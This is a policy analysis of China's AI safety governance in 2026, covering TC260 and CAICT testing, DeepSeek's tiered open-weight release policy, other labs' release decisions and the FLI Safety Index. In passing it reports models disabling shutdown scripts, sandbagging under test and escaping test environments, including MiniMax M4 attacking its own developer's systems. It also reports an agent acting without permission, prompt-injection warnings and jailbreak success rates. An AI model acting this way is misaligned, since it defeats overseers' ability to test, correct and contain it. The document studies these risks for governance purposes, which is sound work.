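Compulsory testing may also help with frontier testing, which needs the same kinds of people. To file a chatbot, a company needs people who write hostile questions, build filters, keep records and hold back a launch until the results are good enough. Adding 200 questions about pathogens to an existing set is easier than persuading a company with no testers to hire some. Engineers who have trained a model to refuse political questions can use the same methods to make it refuse questions about weapons.

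Testing with question sets works much better for misuse than for loss of control. A model resists shutdown through its actions, so to catch it testers need a realistic environment with files, tools and a reason to misbehave. In early 2026 the state think tank CAICT published results for agents that run on phones and other devices. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks. Training models to pass question sets would be likely to produce this result. In May 2026 Concordia AI's own monitoring found a similar split, with safeguards against misuse improving while safety from loss of control stagnated. The question sets may not explain the split, however, because loss of control may simply be the harder problem.

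Regulators can take up a new subject quickly when they want to. In February 2026 the operators of a government database of software flaws issued a warning about OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread rapidly in China. In March the national cyber emergency team warned about malicious plugins and hidden instructions on web pages, and the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using the agent safely. TC260 then drafted a practice guide for installing, running and removing it, and an industry alliance began testing cloud providers, all within a few months. The main worries were leaked data and hijacked computers, which officials already knew how to handle, so the episode is weaker evidence of how quickly they would act on a model that deceives its testers.

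### TC260 and its frameworks

TC260 is well placed to bring frontier risk into the compulsory tests. It wrote the standard that contains the question sets, and it publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is voluntary and covers a much wider range of risks. Adding loss of control from the framework to the standard would not require a new law.

TC260's first framework, from September 2024, already had substantial coverage of frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. Version 2.0, a year later, added discussion of open-source model misuse and falling demand for labour. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the mention of open-source misuse a significant development but found the remedy unsatisfying, because TC260 only recommended better assessment of how flaws spread from such models.

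TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the CAC supervised, came out on 14 September, the day after Chen's essay. It makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles and calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. It describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. TC260 says in the preface that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that its speed and direction might go beyond what humans can foresee and control. Western safety researchers discuss the same dangers.

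The framework is also an industrial policy document. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the top priority and lists foreign export controls among the safety risks. A company could therefore follow much of the framework without testing for deception.

The framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar whose interview with state television appears in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The CAC seems to prefer working this way. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that after its rules on generative AI, the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding rules and instead kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates. The CAC has since joined four other agencies in issuing binding rules on AI companions, so it will still issue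 them when the harm is visible and the victims are children.

Officials admit that testing lags behind the framework. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the CAC, said in CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked regular professional tests of poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. If regulators don't yet test guardrails regularly, they probably don't test for less familiar risks either.

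A new working group on AI safety, which TC260 set up in March 2026, may speed things up. Its head is Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting. His four deputies come from CAICT, the cyber emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre that evaluates information security. Of the six priorities TC260 announced in April, agents and guardrails are the closest to frontier risk.

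The committee's work on agents is the more advanced of the two. Concordia AI describes a 90-page TC260 report that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaked data and unauthorised tool use, but the report also recommends limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. If TC260 turns these recommendations into a test with a pass mark, preventing loss of control will become part of company safety teams' routine work.

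### CAICT's benchmark and the missing names

CAICT has gone further than TC260 towards actual tests. Its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, from February 2026, added a frontier safety category covering deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for agents and for industries such as energy and finance.

CAICT may include a risk in its benchmark without publishing test results for it. ChinAI noted that the first version, from April 2024, already included items on whether a model seeks power or is hostile to humanity, but the results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the safety of coding models. For the first half of 2026, it announced tests on only part of the new benchmark, and *AI Safety in China #26* said it was unclear when the full range of frontier tests would take place.

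In 2025, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. *AI Safety in China #24* gives the main figures. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models resisted only 53.7 percent of the time when testers asked them to rewrite code for malicious purposes, and refused less than 40 percent of the time when testers used more advanced tricks.

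CAICT, a state body, reported serious findings about a frontier risk but did not name the two high-risk models. They could be the two DeepSeek models tested, or DeepSeek's models could be among the safest. Without the names, a business choosing a coding model can't avoid the high-risk ones, and a researcher can't check whether the next version is better. The companies also avoid embarrassment, which is one of the few pressures on them when no law sets a limit.

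Anonymity makes companies more willing to cooperate, because they know the tester won't shame them. CAICT works with an industry alliance to get them to take part. This argument for anonymity is weaker for the coding tests, since the models were open-source and CAICT could have tested them without permission.

CAICT does sometimes name a model. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6 percent of DeepSeek R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. ChinAI's summary of the same CAICT report names R1 but not the two models most likely to help a hacker.

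CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. More companies may volunteer because they can show a certificate to customers, but those that expect to do badly can choose not to take part.

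## How Chinese developers decide whether to release a model

None of China's compulsory tests sets a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model's weights, so each developer decides for itself. Outsiders mostly had to guess a developer's reasoning from what it did at a launch. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a general rule in the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. Because this is a summary, DeepSeek may have fuller internal rules.

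### DeepSeek's three evaluations

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but not content safety, the main subject of the compulsory tests. DeepSeek uses "systemic risk" and "frontier risk" interchangeably, according to National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026).

For each risk, DeepSeek asks whether the model can do the dangerous thing, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in a given channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Cheng (2026) sets out these questions in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a detailed account for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi.

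For cyberattacks, testers might first give the model a program with a known flaw and see whether it can break in. They might then give it an ordinary office task and see whether it breaks into anything without being asked. Finally, they would repeat the tests with filters switched on. DeepSeek separates ability from tendency because a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so is a different case from one that has both the ability and the tendency, as Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

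DeepSeek then turns the results into a risk estimate. Staff must record how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how uncertain they are and why. They must also record the model's marginal contribution, meaning what it adds to existing risk, and its cumulative contribution, which presumably means the risk that builds up over many releases.

The answer to the third question depends on how the model is released. DeepSeek can place filters between the user and the model on its own website, or when other companies' software calls the model over the internet. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters. DeepSeek therefore approves the two kinds of release separately, so a model cleared for the website does not automatically qualify for open weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). Before it releases any weights, DeepSeek has to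 test the model on all four risks without the external filters.

### The three tiers

DeepSeek sorts each model it is considering releasing into one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models. It does this separately for each risk and ignores the model's overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

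- **L1:** the candidate is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish the weights once it passes the usual safety assessment.
- **L2:** the candidate matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed models. DeepSeek must compare its risk with a set of red lines, apply its protections strictly and favour those that still work after a download. It must also consider releasing the model in stages.
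- **L3:** the candidate matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

From L2 upwards, DeepSeek's ethics committee must approve any release of weights. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts. The ministry measures of April 2026 probably required DeepSeek to have an ethics committee, but the company went further by giving the committee a veto over open weights.

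A committee like this could still be weak. If each of the seven groups sends one person, the safety team has one seat, while the model and product teams, who usually want to launch, have two between them. DeepSeek also requires the teams that run safety evaluations to be independent of those that manage releases, which protects the test results more than the final decision.

### One model through the tiers

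Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model and wants to release its weights openly. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has no fixed numerical limits, so a real decision would be less clear-cut.

| Risk | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | DeepSeek's candidate | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 85 | 78 | L2 |
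| Chemical and biological risks | 60 | 75 | 55 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 56 | 57 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 65 | 40 | L1 |

The model's results are unremarkable in two areas, but DeepSeek cannot release the model's knowledge of chemistry without also releasing its ability to persuade people. It therefore has to base its decision about the whole model on the L3 result for manipulation.

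DeepSeek could try to document a safety margin, or offer the model only through its own service if that service passes a separate assessment. If it judged the remaining risk unacceptable, it could pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng Technology's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). If its engineers retrained the model and the manipulation score fell to 52, the candidate would be L2 for both manipulation and cyberattacks. DeepSeek could then release the weights, provided the red-line analysis was satisfactory and the committee agreed.

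Now suppose that DeepSeek waits without changing the model. A month later, an American company starts selling a model that scores 62 for manipulation, and DeepSeek's candidate drops from L3 to L2. Two months after that, Moonshot releases the weights of a model that scores 80 for cyberattacks and 58 for manipulation. DeepSeek's candidate is now L1 in every category, so the company can publish the same weights it could not publish three months earlier, without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

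### A threshold that moves with competitors

The reasoning behind a moving threshold is sound, though limited. If criminals can already download a better hacking model, a slightly weaker one from DeepSeek adds little to what they can do. DeepSeek would lose users and protect almost nobody by withholding it.

But the strongest open-weight model may itself be dangerous. A DeepSeek model slightly worse at hacking than Zhipu's GLM 5.3 would be rated L1 for cyberattacks even if it too could turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks. DeepSeek promises not to release any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable, so it could still hold back an L1 model, but the L1 rating gives nobody a special reason to check for that risk.

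Several companies following this rule could also gradually raise the level of danger together. An L1 release cannot raise it by much, because something stronger is already available, but an L2 release can. After one company makes an L2 release, its rivals can classify more dangerous models as L1. Each step may look small to the committee that approves it, while nobody decides whether the total increase is acceptable. DeepSeek's best protection against this is its requirement to record a model's cumulative contribution, if its staff take it seriously.

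A model that is slightly weaker than its rivals but runs on much cheaper hardware also puts a dangerous ability within reach of more people. Developers would miss this risk if they compared only the models' abilities.

The rule also makes DeepSeek's caution depend on which models American companies sell. If they keep their strongest models off the market, DeepSeek can only compare its own models with weaker closed ones, so its models reach L3 sooner than they would if the Americans sold everything they had.

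The policy probably restricts DeepSeek very little for now. Based on Concordia AI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro would be L1 in every area. The policy will become a real constraint only when DeepSeek builds a model that surpasses all other open-weight models in a dangerous capability.

### Red lines and yellow lines

DeepSeek refers to the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for its categories of red lines. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote this framework, and published the first version in July 2025 as a guide for developers of general-purpose models.

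In that version, a red line is a threshold of intolerable risk, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model may be approaching one. The two lines create three zones. In the green zone, a developer can deploy the model normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, it should strengthen its protections and control who gets access. In the red zone, it should suspend deployment, development or both. Hypothetically, a model might cross the yellow line for biological risk when it can solve laboratory problems as well as a specialist, and the red line when it could enable a novice to produce a dangerous pathogen.

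The laboratory tested recent models against these lines in 2025 and found none in the red zone. It put most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they were good at changing people's minds.

DeepSeek uses its tiers, which depend on competitors' models, to decide when it must look closely at a model. It then uses red lines, which depend on harm, to decide what to do about what it finds. A yellow line would be a better way to decide when to look closely, because it also depends on harm and wouldn't change when Moonshot or Anthropic released something new. DeepSeek could remove much of the weakness in its policy by requiring a red-line analysis of every model past a yellow line, whatever its tier.

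Under the framework, developers should also consider where a model will run, who might use it to cause harm, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer control where the model runs or who uses it. Safety then depends almost entirely on the model lacking harmful abilities or having protections that are hard to remove.

### Who could check the safety margin

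DeepSeek has not said how large a safety margin must be. It only has to document the margin internally, and it has not committed to publishing the full analysis. It does promise a statement with every new model that confirms it carried out the assessment, lists the risks covered, summarizes the results and gives the reasons for the release. A reader could use this statement to check whether DeepSeek followed its procedure, but probably not whether a margin was wide enough.

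Concordia AI is the obvious candidate for an outside check. It co-wrote the framework behind the red lines, so it understands them well, and on 25 November it published its findings on V4 Pro, including the unflattering ones about shutdown scripts. But DeepSeek chose Concordia AI and could choose another assessor, or none, next time. The published conditions don't require an outside assessment before an L3 release, and the committee invites experts only when it sees a need.

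The state could ask to see the analysis, but no routine procedure requires it to. DeepSeek has not published its internal tests, and Chang and Hsiao report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that Beijing's cautious approach encourages companies to keep such information confidential. A Chinese company would be especially nervous about publishing an analysis of how close a model comes to helping someone build a weapon. Perhaps nobody should publish such an analysis in full, because it could show attackers what to try.

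Independent researchers can test open weights much more thoroughly than a closed model, but only after the release, when a bad result can no longer prevent it. Testing the hosted service before the release is of limited help, because its filters hide how the model behaves without them. Developers would probably do best to give a few outsiders supervised access to the unfiltered model some weeks before publication. DeepSeek's policy allows this, but the company has not promised to do it.

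### Comparison with Meta's framework

Meta is the most useful Western company to compare with DeepSeek, because it too was known for open weights when it published its safety framework. The framework first identified catastrophic outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a large, well-defended company. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" such an outcome if it could not reduce the risk. If a model would give significant help without making the outcome possible, Meta would not release it until protections had reduced the risk.

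Meta's thresholds are therefore easier to connect to a particular harm than DeepSeek's tiers. But Meta's most serious threshold also depends on what competitors' models can do, because a model does not "uniquely" enable something that people can already do with another company's model. DeepSeek makes this comparison openly, and it also covers manipulation and loss of control, which Meta left out.

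DeepSeek is more specific than Meta about who decides. It names a committee, sets a minimum size and lists the teams it draws on, while Meta left decisions to senior managers after a review by several teams. In both cases, the people who decide work for the company that wants to launch the model. Both companies provide for outside experts, but neither gives any outsider the power to stop a release or the right to see the whole analysis beforehand. The most important weakness in DeepSeek's policy, the unchecked margin, is therefore found in both countries.

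### Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax

Other Chinese companies made release decisions in 2026 that went beyond what the law required. Each responded differently to the danger of hacking.

By 14 August, Zhipu had announced GLM 5.3 but not yet published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, attributes the delay to cybersecurity risk. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model had found flaws in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Zhipu also offered to let maintainers of open-source software have a GLM model scan their code for bugs. It admitted that it could not control how people modified the weights once they were public.

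Such a delay helps only with flaws that defenders find and fix before the weights come out, and users are often slow to install fixes. Zhipu may also have trained the model to refuse more requests. In *More refusals than 5.2*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user complained that GLM 5.3 refused things in exactly Claude's language. One complaint is weak evidence, and people who have the weights can often train refusals away.

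Moonshot announced on 24 October that it had made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It had removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the environments in which the model practises tasks. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports in *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) that the model scored 81 percent on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without these measures.

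Filtering the training data should work better than refusals once a model has been downloaded, because an attacker has to teach the model something it never learned. But the filtered model still scored a high 81 percent and beat its predecessor. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish open weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber abilities. Taken literally, this rule is loose enough to permit any open model weaker at hacking than the best closed one, which is roughly where DeepSeek's L3 begins.

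When MiniMax launched its M4 model in early December, it restricted some abilities in the public version and offered them separately to a small number of approved research institutions in China. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, by Ma (2026) in the state-run Global Times, gives the company's reasons. During training and testing, M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes with no publicly known breaks. It also found serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source code that companies rely on. It chained flaws together to escape from its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, after which the company strengthened its defences.

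It is unclear whether testers had told M4 to attack those systems. If they had, the episode shows that the model could be misused. If they had not, it is an early sign of loss of control. It is also unclear how MiniMax restricted the public version. Removing an ability from the weights would protect people much better than training the model to refuse.

A few known institutions are easier to monitor than everyone on the internet, and they can use the full model for defence. But people everywhere use the same open-source code, and MiniMax's arrangement gives only Chinese institutions the strongest tool for finding flaws in it.

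That arrangement also suits the Chinese government. In July, officials and AI companies discussed export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). In mid-October, China proposed a ban on exporting technology that uses AI to create and mutate malware, along with limits on tools that find software flaws automatically. Moonshot must have planned its data filtering before the October proposal, because filtering takes place during training, but it may have known about the July talks. MiniMax launched its M4 model weeks after the proposal, so its decision could reflect fear of breaking a coming rule just as easily as concern about hackers.

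### The case for open weights

DeepSeek gives several reasons for continuing to publish weights. Researchers can study the model, outsiders can check how it behaves, businesses can keep their data on their own machines, and defenders can adapt it to their needs. Having many copies of good models also makes the world less dependent on any one supplier.

The best evidence for the defensive argument is an incident from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, as Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Because a safeguard meant to stop attackers was hindering its investigation, Hugging Face used an open model, Zhipu's GLM 5.2, to analyse the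 code instead.

Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that getting special access to closed models is much harder for academics who study attacks than for those who study defence. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restrictions on American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable abilities. He also objects to leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies.

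These are good arguments for having capable open models, but weaker ones for publishing every new model's weights immediately. Hugging Face managed with GLM 5.2, which Zhipu soon superseded. Zhipu could run its scanning programme for software maintainers entirely on its own servers. Delaying the release of weights by a few months preserves most of the defensive benefit and denies attackers the period when their targets are least prepared.

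The argument against releasing a model's weights is that the developer cannot recall them. If OpenAI finds that a model on its servers helps people make a pathogen, it can add a filter or switch the model off the same day. DeepSeek could do this on its website, but copies and altered versions on other people's machines would keep working. In its policy, DeepSeek promises to follow public reports and research about its models after release. It can use what it learns to improve later models, but not to fix copies people have already downloaded.

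The irreversibility of an open release matters more for some harms than for others. A mistake about cyberattacks is often temporary because software makers can fix the flaws an open model finds, but nobody can issue a similar fix for human biology. Chinese companies' release decisions in 2026 focused on hacking, where the evidence was most visible, but the case for never publishing a model is strongest for biological weapons. Of DeepSeek's four risks, biology should therefore have the widest margin.

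Beijing has so far favored openness. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider their open distribution an unacceptable risk. Openness has also brought China influence, because foreign businesses build on Qwen and other Chinese models while American companies keep even their older ones closed. Concordia AI described the October export proposal as "not the end of open weight". But the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may introduce tiers of its own. If it did, and asked companies for their evidence, someone outside DeepSeek would have the authority to examine the safety margin before release.

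## What Chinese companies publish and promise about safety

DeepSeek's promise to publish a safety statement with every new model departs from industry practice. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found very few safety results that a reader could match to a particular model. The figures below use totals from China Economic Review, which cites Reuters; the second and third rows are calculated by subtraction.

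| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for the model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for the model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The nine timely results matter most because a result published after the weights comes too late for outsiders to object to the release.

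### What the count gets wrong

Counting every release makes the industry look worse than it is, especially companies like Alibaba that release many small models. But even if each of the 31 published results covered ten releases, only 36 percent of the models would be covered.

Starting the count in 2021 also lowers the average, because hardly any developer in any country published tests for frontier risks then. A total for the whole period hides any recent improvement, so a count of 2026 releases alone would better show how Chinese companies behave now.

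The count could overstate the companies' safety testing in other ways. For example, if SemiAnalysis included tests of whether a chatbot insults people, fewer than 31 models would have published tests for biological weapons or loss of control.

Some public safety results come from outside groups rather than from the developers themselves. SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that ranks language models, released its first safety benchmark in September 2023. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* later checked whether SuperCLUE and two other Chinese organisations had kept such benchmarks up to date. Old rankings are of little use to someone choosing a model today.

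### The same question for Western companies

Nobody seems to have made the same count for American or European developers, so 3.6 percent is hard to interpret. Google and Meta have also released many small models, which would lower their percentages in the same way.

A fairer comparison takes one leading model from each company. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, includes such a comparison in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine developers and evidence up to 3 June. The institute's staff collected what each company had published about dangerous abilities.

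All five American companies had published something on both biological and cyber risks. Anthropic asked nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to try to get dangerous help from Claude Opus 4.7. They found the model good at pulling together published work and weak at anything that needed a new approach. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model posed a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and a moderate or lower risk with them. Elon Musk's xAI published much less on Grok 4.1 and did not assign it a risk level.

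The institute found no published tests in either area for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. It also found none from Mistral, the leading French developer.

Zhipu reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a test of whether AI can find flaws in real open-source software. Anthropic used the same test as evidence about the danger of Claude Opus 4.7. Zhipu presented its score as a measure of what GLM-5 could do, so the institute did not accept it as risk assessment. The score is useful information about the model's hacking ability, but Zhipu did not say whether the result worried it or what score would have.

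The gap remains even when each company is judged on its best model, but it is between five American companies and all the others in the sample. The sample also leaves out Tencent, whose Hy4 system card would have improved China's results.

### The Seoul commitments

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 developers that originally signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories agreed to assess severe risks before releasing a model, set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and explain how they would stay below those thresholds. If they could not, they would not develop or release the model. They also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but could leave out details that would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

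Outsiders can easily check whether signatories have published their safety frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary written after the summer of 2025, found that none of the Chinese signatories, some of which joined after Seoul, had fulfilled the commitments. It called compliance elsewhere patchy. In June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Zhipu. Seven of the nine companies in its index had signed in Seoul, and all of those except Zhipu and Mistral had published frameworks.

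Zhipu may have internal rules that cover much of what it promised. Its decision to hold back the weights of GLM 5.3 suggests someone there considered the risks. But a threshold is most useful when a company writes it down before it has a finished model to sell, and outsiders can see whether the company later changes it.

### The Chinese pledge and its second version

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance, which belongs to the state think tank CAICT. These covered much more of the Chinese industry than the Seoul commitments had. AI Frontiers says they closely mirror the Seoul text.

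The companies agreed to set up safety teams, manage risk throughout a model's life, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can and can't do, and support research on frontier safety. The pledge seems to have had no equivalent of Seoul's deadline for publishing a framework. That makes it much harder to tell whether anyone has kept it, because a company can hire a team and run tests without telling anybody. Since *anquan* is such a broad word, the staff who prepare a chatbot for its government filing might count as the safety team.

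Some companies have probably kept some of their safety promises. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu and Alibaba slightly better marks because both have dedicated safety teams. If SemiAnalysis's count is even roughly right, companies have most obviously neglected their promise of openness.

The companies restated the pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. This time the pledge was made under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing institutions that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. DeepSeek was not listed. A company might drop out because it objects to the new wording, dislikes public events, or overlooked the request, so little can be inferred from DeepSeek's absence.

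Nobody was responsible for checking whether signatories kept the pledge, and the association was in no position to do so. According to AI Frontiers, the association had no staff or budget of its own, or even a Chinese-language website, when the commentary appeared.

Whether a Chinese company signed a safety pledge has been a poor guide to what it later published. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments but had not produced a framework two years later. DeepSeek signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the 2025 pledge, but its December 2026 policy is close to the Seoul terms, except that it leaves the safety margin undefined.

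### Grades for Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek

The institute also asked seven experts to grade the companies. They marked six areas from A to F, and the institute averaged the results on a scale where an A is worth 4. Here are the three Chinese companies beside the best American one, Meta and Mistral:

| Area | Anthropic | Meta | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
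| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | D- | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C- | D- | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | D+ | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D+ | D | D | D- | D- |
| **Overall** | C+ (2.66) | D+ (1.32) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | F (0.33) |

Zhipu and DeepSeek had both slipped from a D in the previous edition, while Alibaba stayed where it was.

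The reviewers praised Zhipu for being more open than its Chinese peers, and for its arrangements for responding to incidents and reducing threats when it uses models internally. Alibaba did better than they expected on safety benchmarks and was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They also thought Alibaba had responded properly after one of its agents acted without permission. They found little to praise at DeepSeek.

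The institute gave all three companies the same recommendations, word for word: publish a safety framework and a governance structure, do more safety research than regulators ask for, and set up a whistleblower policy. The reviewers called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity". That criticism seems fair for a company that says it is building AGI. But the identical advice for an online shopping giant and a lab with a few flagship models suggests that the reviewers had little specific evidence.

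The Chinese companies did best in current harms, where the grades depend most on how models behave in other people's tests. Zhipu and Alibaba both beat Meta there, and xAI got an F. The Chinese companies did worst where grades depend on what a company has written down. Companies that do more than they publish would get grades like these, but so would companies that train their models to refuse bad requests, as Chinese law requires, and do little else.

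### What the reviewers thought of Western frameworks

The reviewers also criticized the American companies, concluding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause on their own if a model came too close to a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Several pointed out that if every company may relax its rules when a rival does, the rules will tend to get weaker everywhere.

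DeepSeek's tiers have much the same problem, but DeepSeek wrote its policy after the leading American companies had already moved in this direction. Because the companies that made a unilateral promise have withdrawn it, DeepSeek is harder to criticise for not making one.

The American frameworks have other weaknesses. Their thresholds are rarely numerical, so outsiders can't tell in advance what result would trigger stronger protections. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group. The reviewers could not find anyone at xAI with clear authority to decide, and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI finished below Zhipu and Alibaba overall, although it had a framework and they did not.

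Outside testing also has limits in America. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their testers, which may make the testers less independent. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using a model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it, so the tests would have come too late to prevent any trouble the model caused inside the company.

No company got more than a D+ for existential safety. Anthropic has published a plan, which the reviewers considered inadequate, while DeepSeek has not published one.

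### Objections to the index

The Future of Life Institute itself raises the most serious objection to its assessment. It relies mainly on public information, so it struggles to tell whether a company does little safety work or just discloses little of it. The institute tried to fill the gaps with a survey. Five companies answered, including Zhipu, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Its reviewers therefore had less information about those three, and a company that was cautious about talking to a foreign campaign group would look worse.

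Some of the measures suit Western companies better. Information sharing has ten indicators, and half of them concern taking part in particular schemes:

- reporting to a process run by the G7, of which China isn't a member
- signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI
- keeping the Seoul commitments
- answering the institute's own survey
- endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe

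A company could publish excellent test results and still do badly on this list. The last item is also a political position, which a developer might reject for respectable reasons. These flaws probably had a limited effect on the grades, because reviewers could weight each indicator as they liked and most of the Chinese companies' worst grades came in other areas.

That freedom also makes the grades hard to interpret. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, and not every expert marked every area, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. The governance grades look odd as a result. Alibaba got a D- even though the institute records that it retaliated against an employee who reported a sexual assault, while Zhipu, with no reported incident of this kind, got an F. The reviewers were divided over how to grade a company with no known record, and this seems to have lowered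 Zhipu's grade.

The institute tried to be fair to Chinese companies. It gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each area and explained that companies there often treat voluntary standards, and even drafts, as if they were mandatory. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, directs a safety institute in Beijing. The reviewers gave the Chinese companies some credit for the regulations they work under, which if anything raised the companies' grades.

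The index is also already out of date. By December 2026 Zhipu had released GLM 5.3 in stages and DeepSeek had published its policy, so the complaint that DeepSeek has no framework no longer holds. Meta's 2025 framework left out loss of control, but the index's reviewers noted that Meta had since added provisions on it. The grades describe the first half of 2026 fairly well but shouldn't be given much weight after that.

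### Tests that stay inside the company

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company that may do more safety work than it shows. Chang and Hsiao reported in 2025 that it had run frontier-risk tests without publishing them. If the reports are right, DeepSeek was doing at least some safety work even though it was one of SemiAnalysis's silent companies for most of its releases.

The reports don't show that DeepSeek's tests were good. Testing a model for biological risk can mean asking it fifty questions about viruses, or having a team of specialists spend a month trying to get a usable protocol out of it. Without the methods, nobody outside DeepSeek can tell which of these its tests were more like. The reports also don't show that a bad result ever delayed a model. They show that DeepSeek didn't ignore frontier risk in 2025, but little beyond that.

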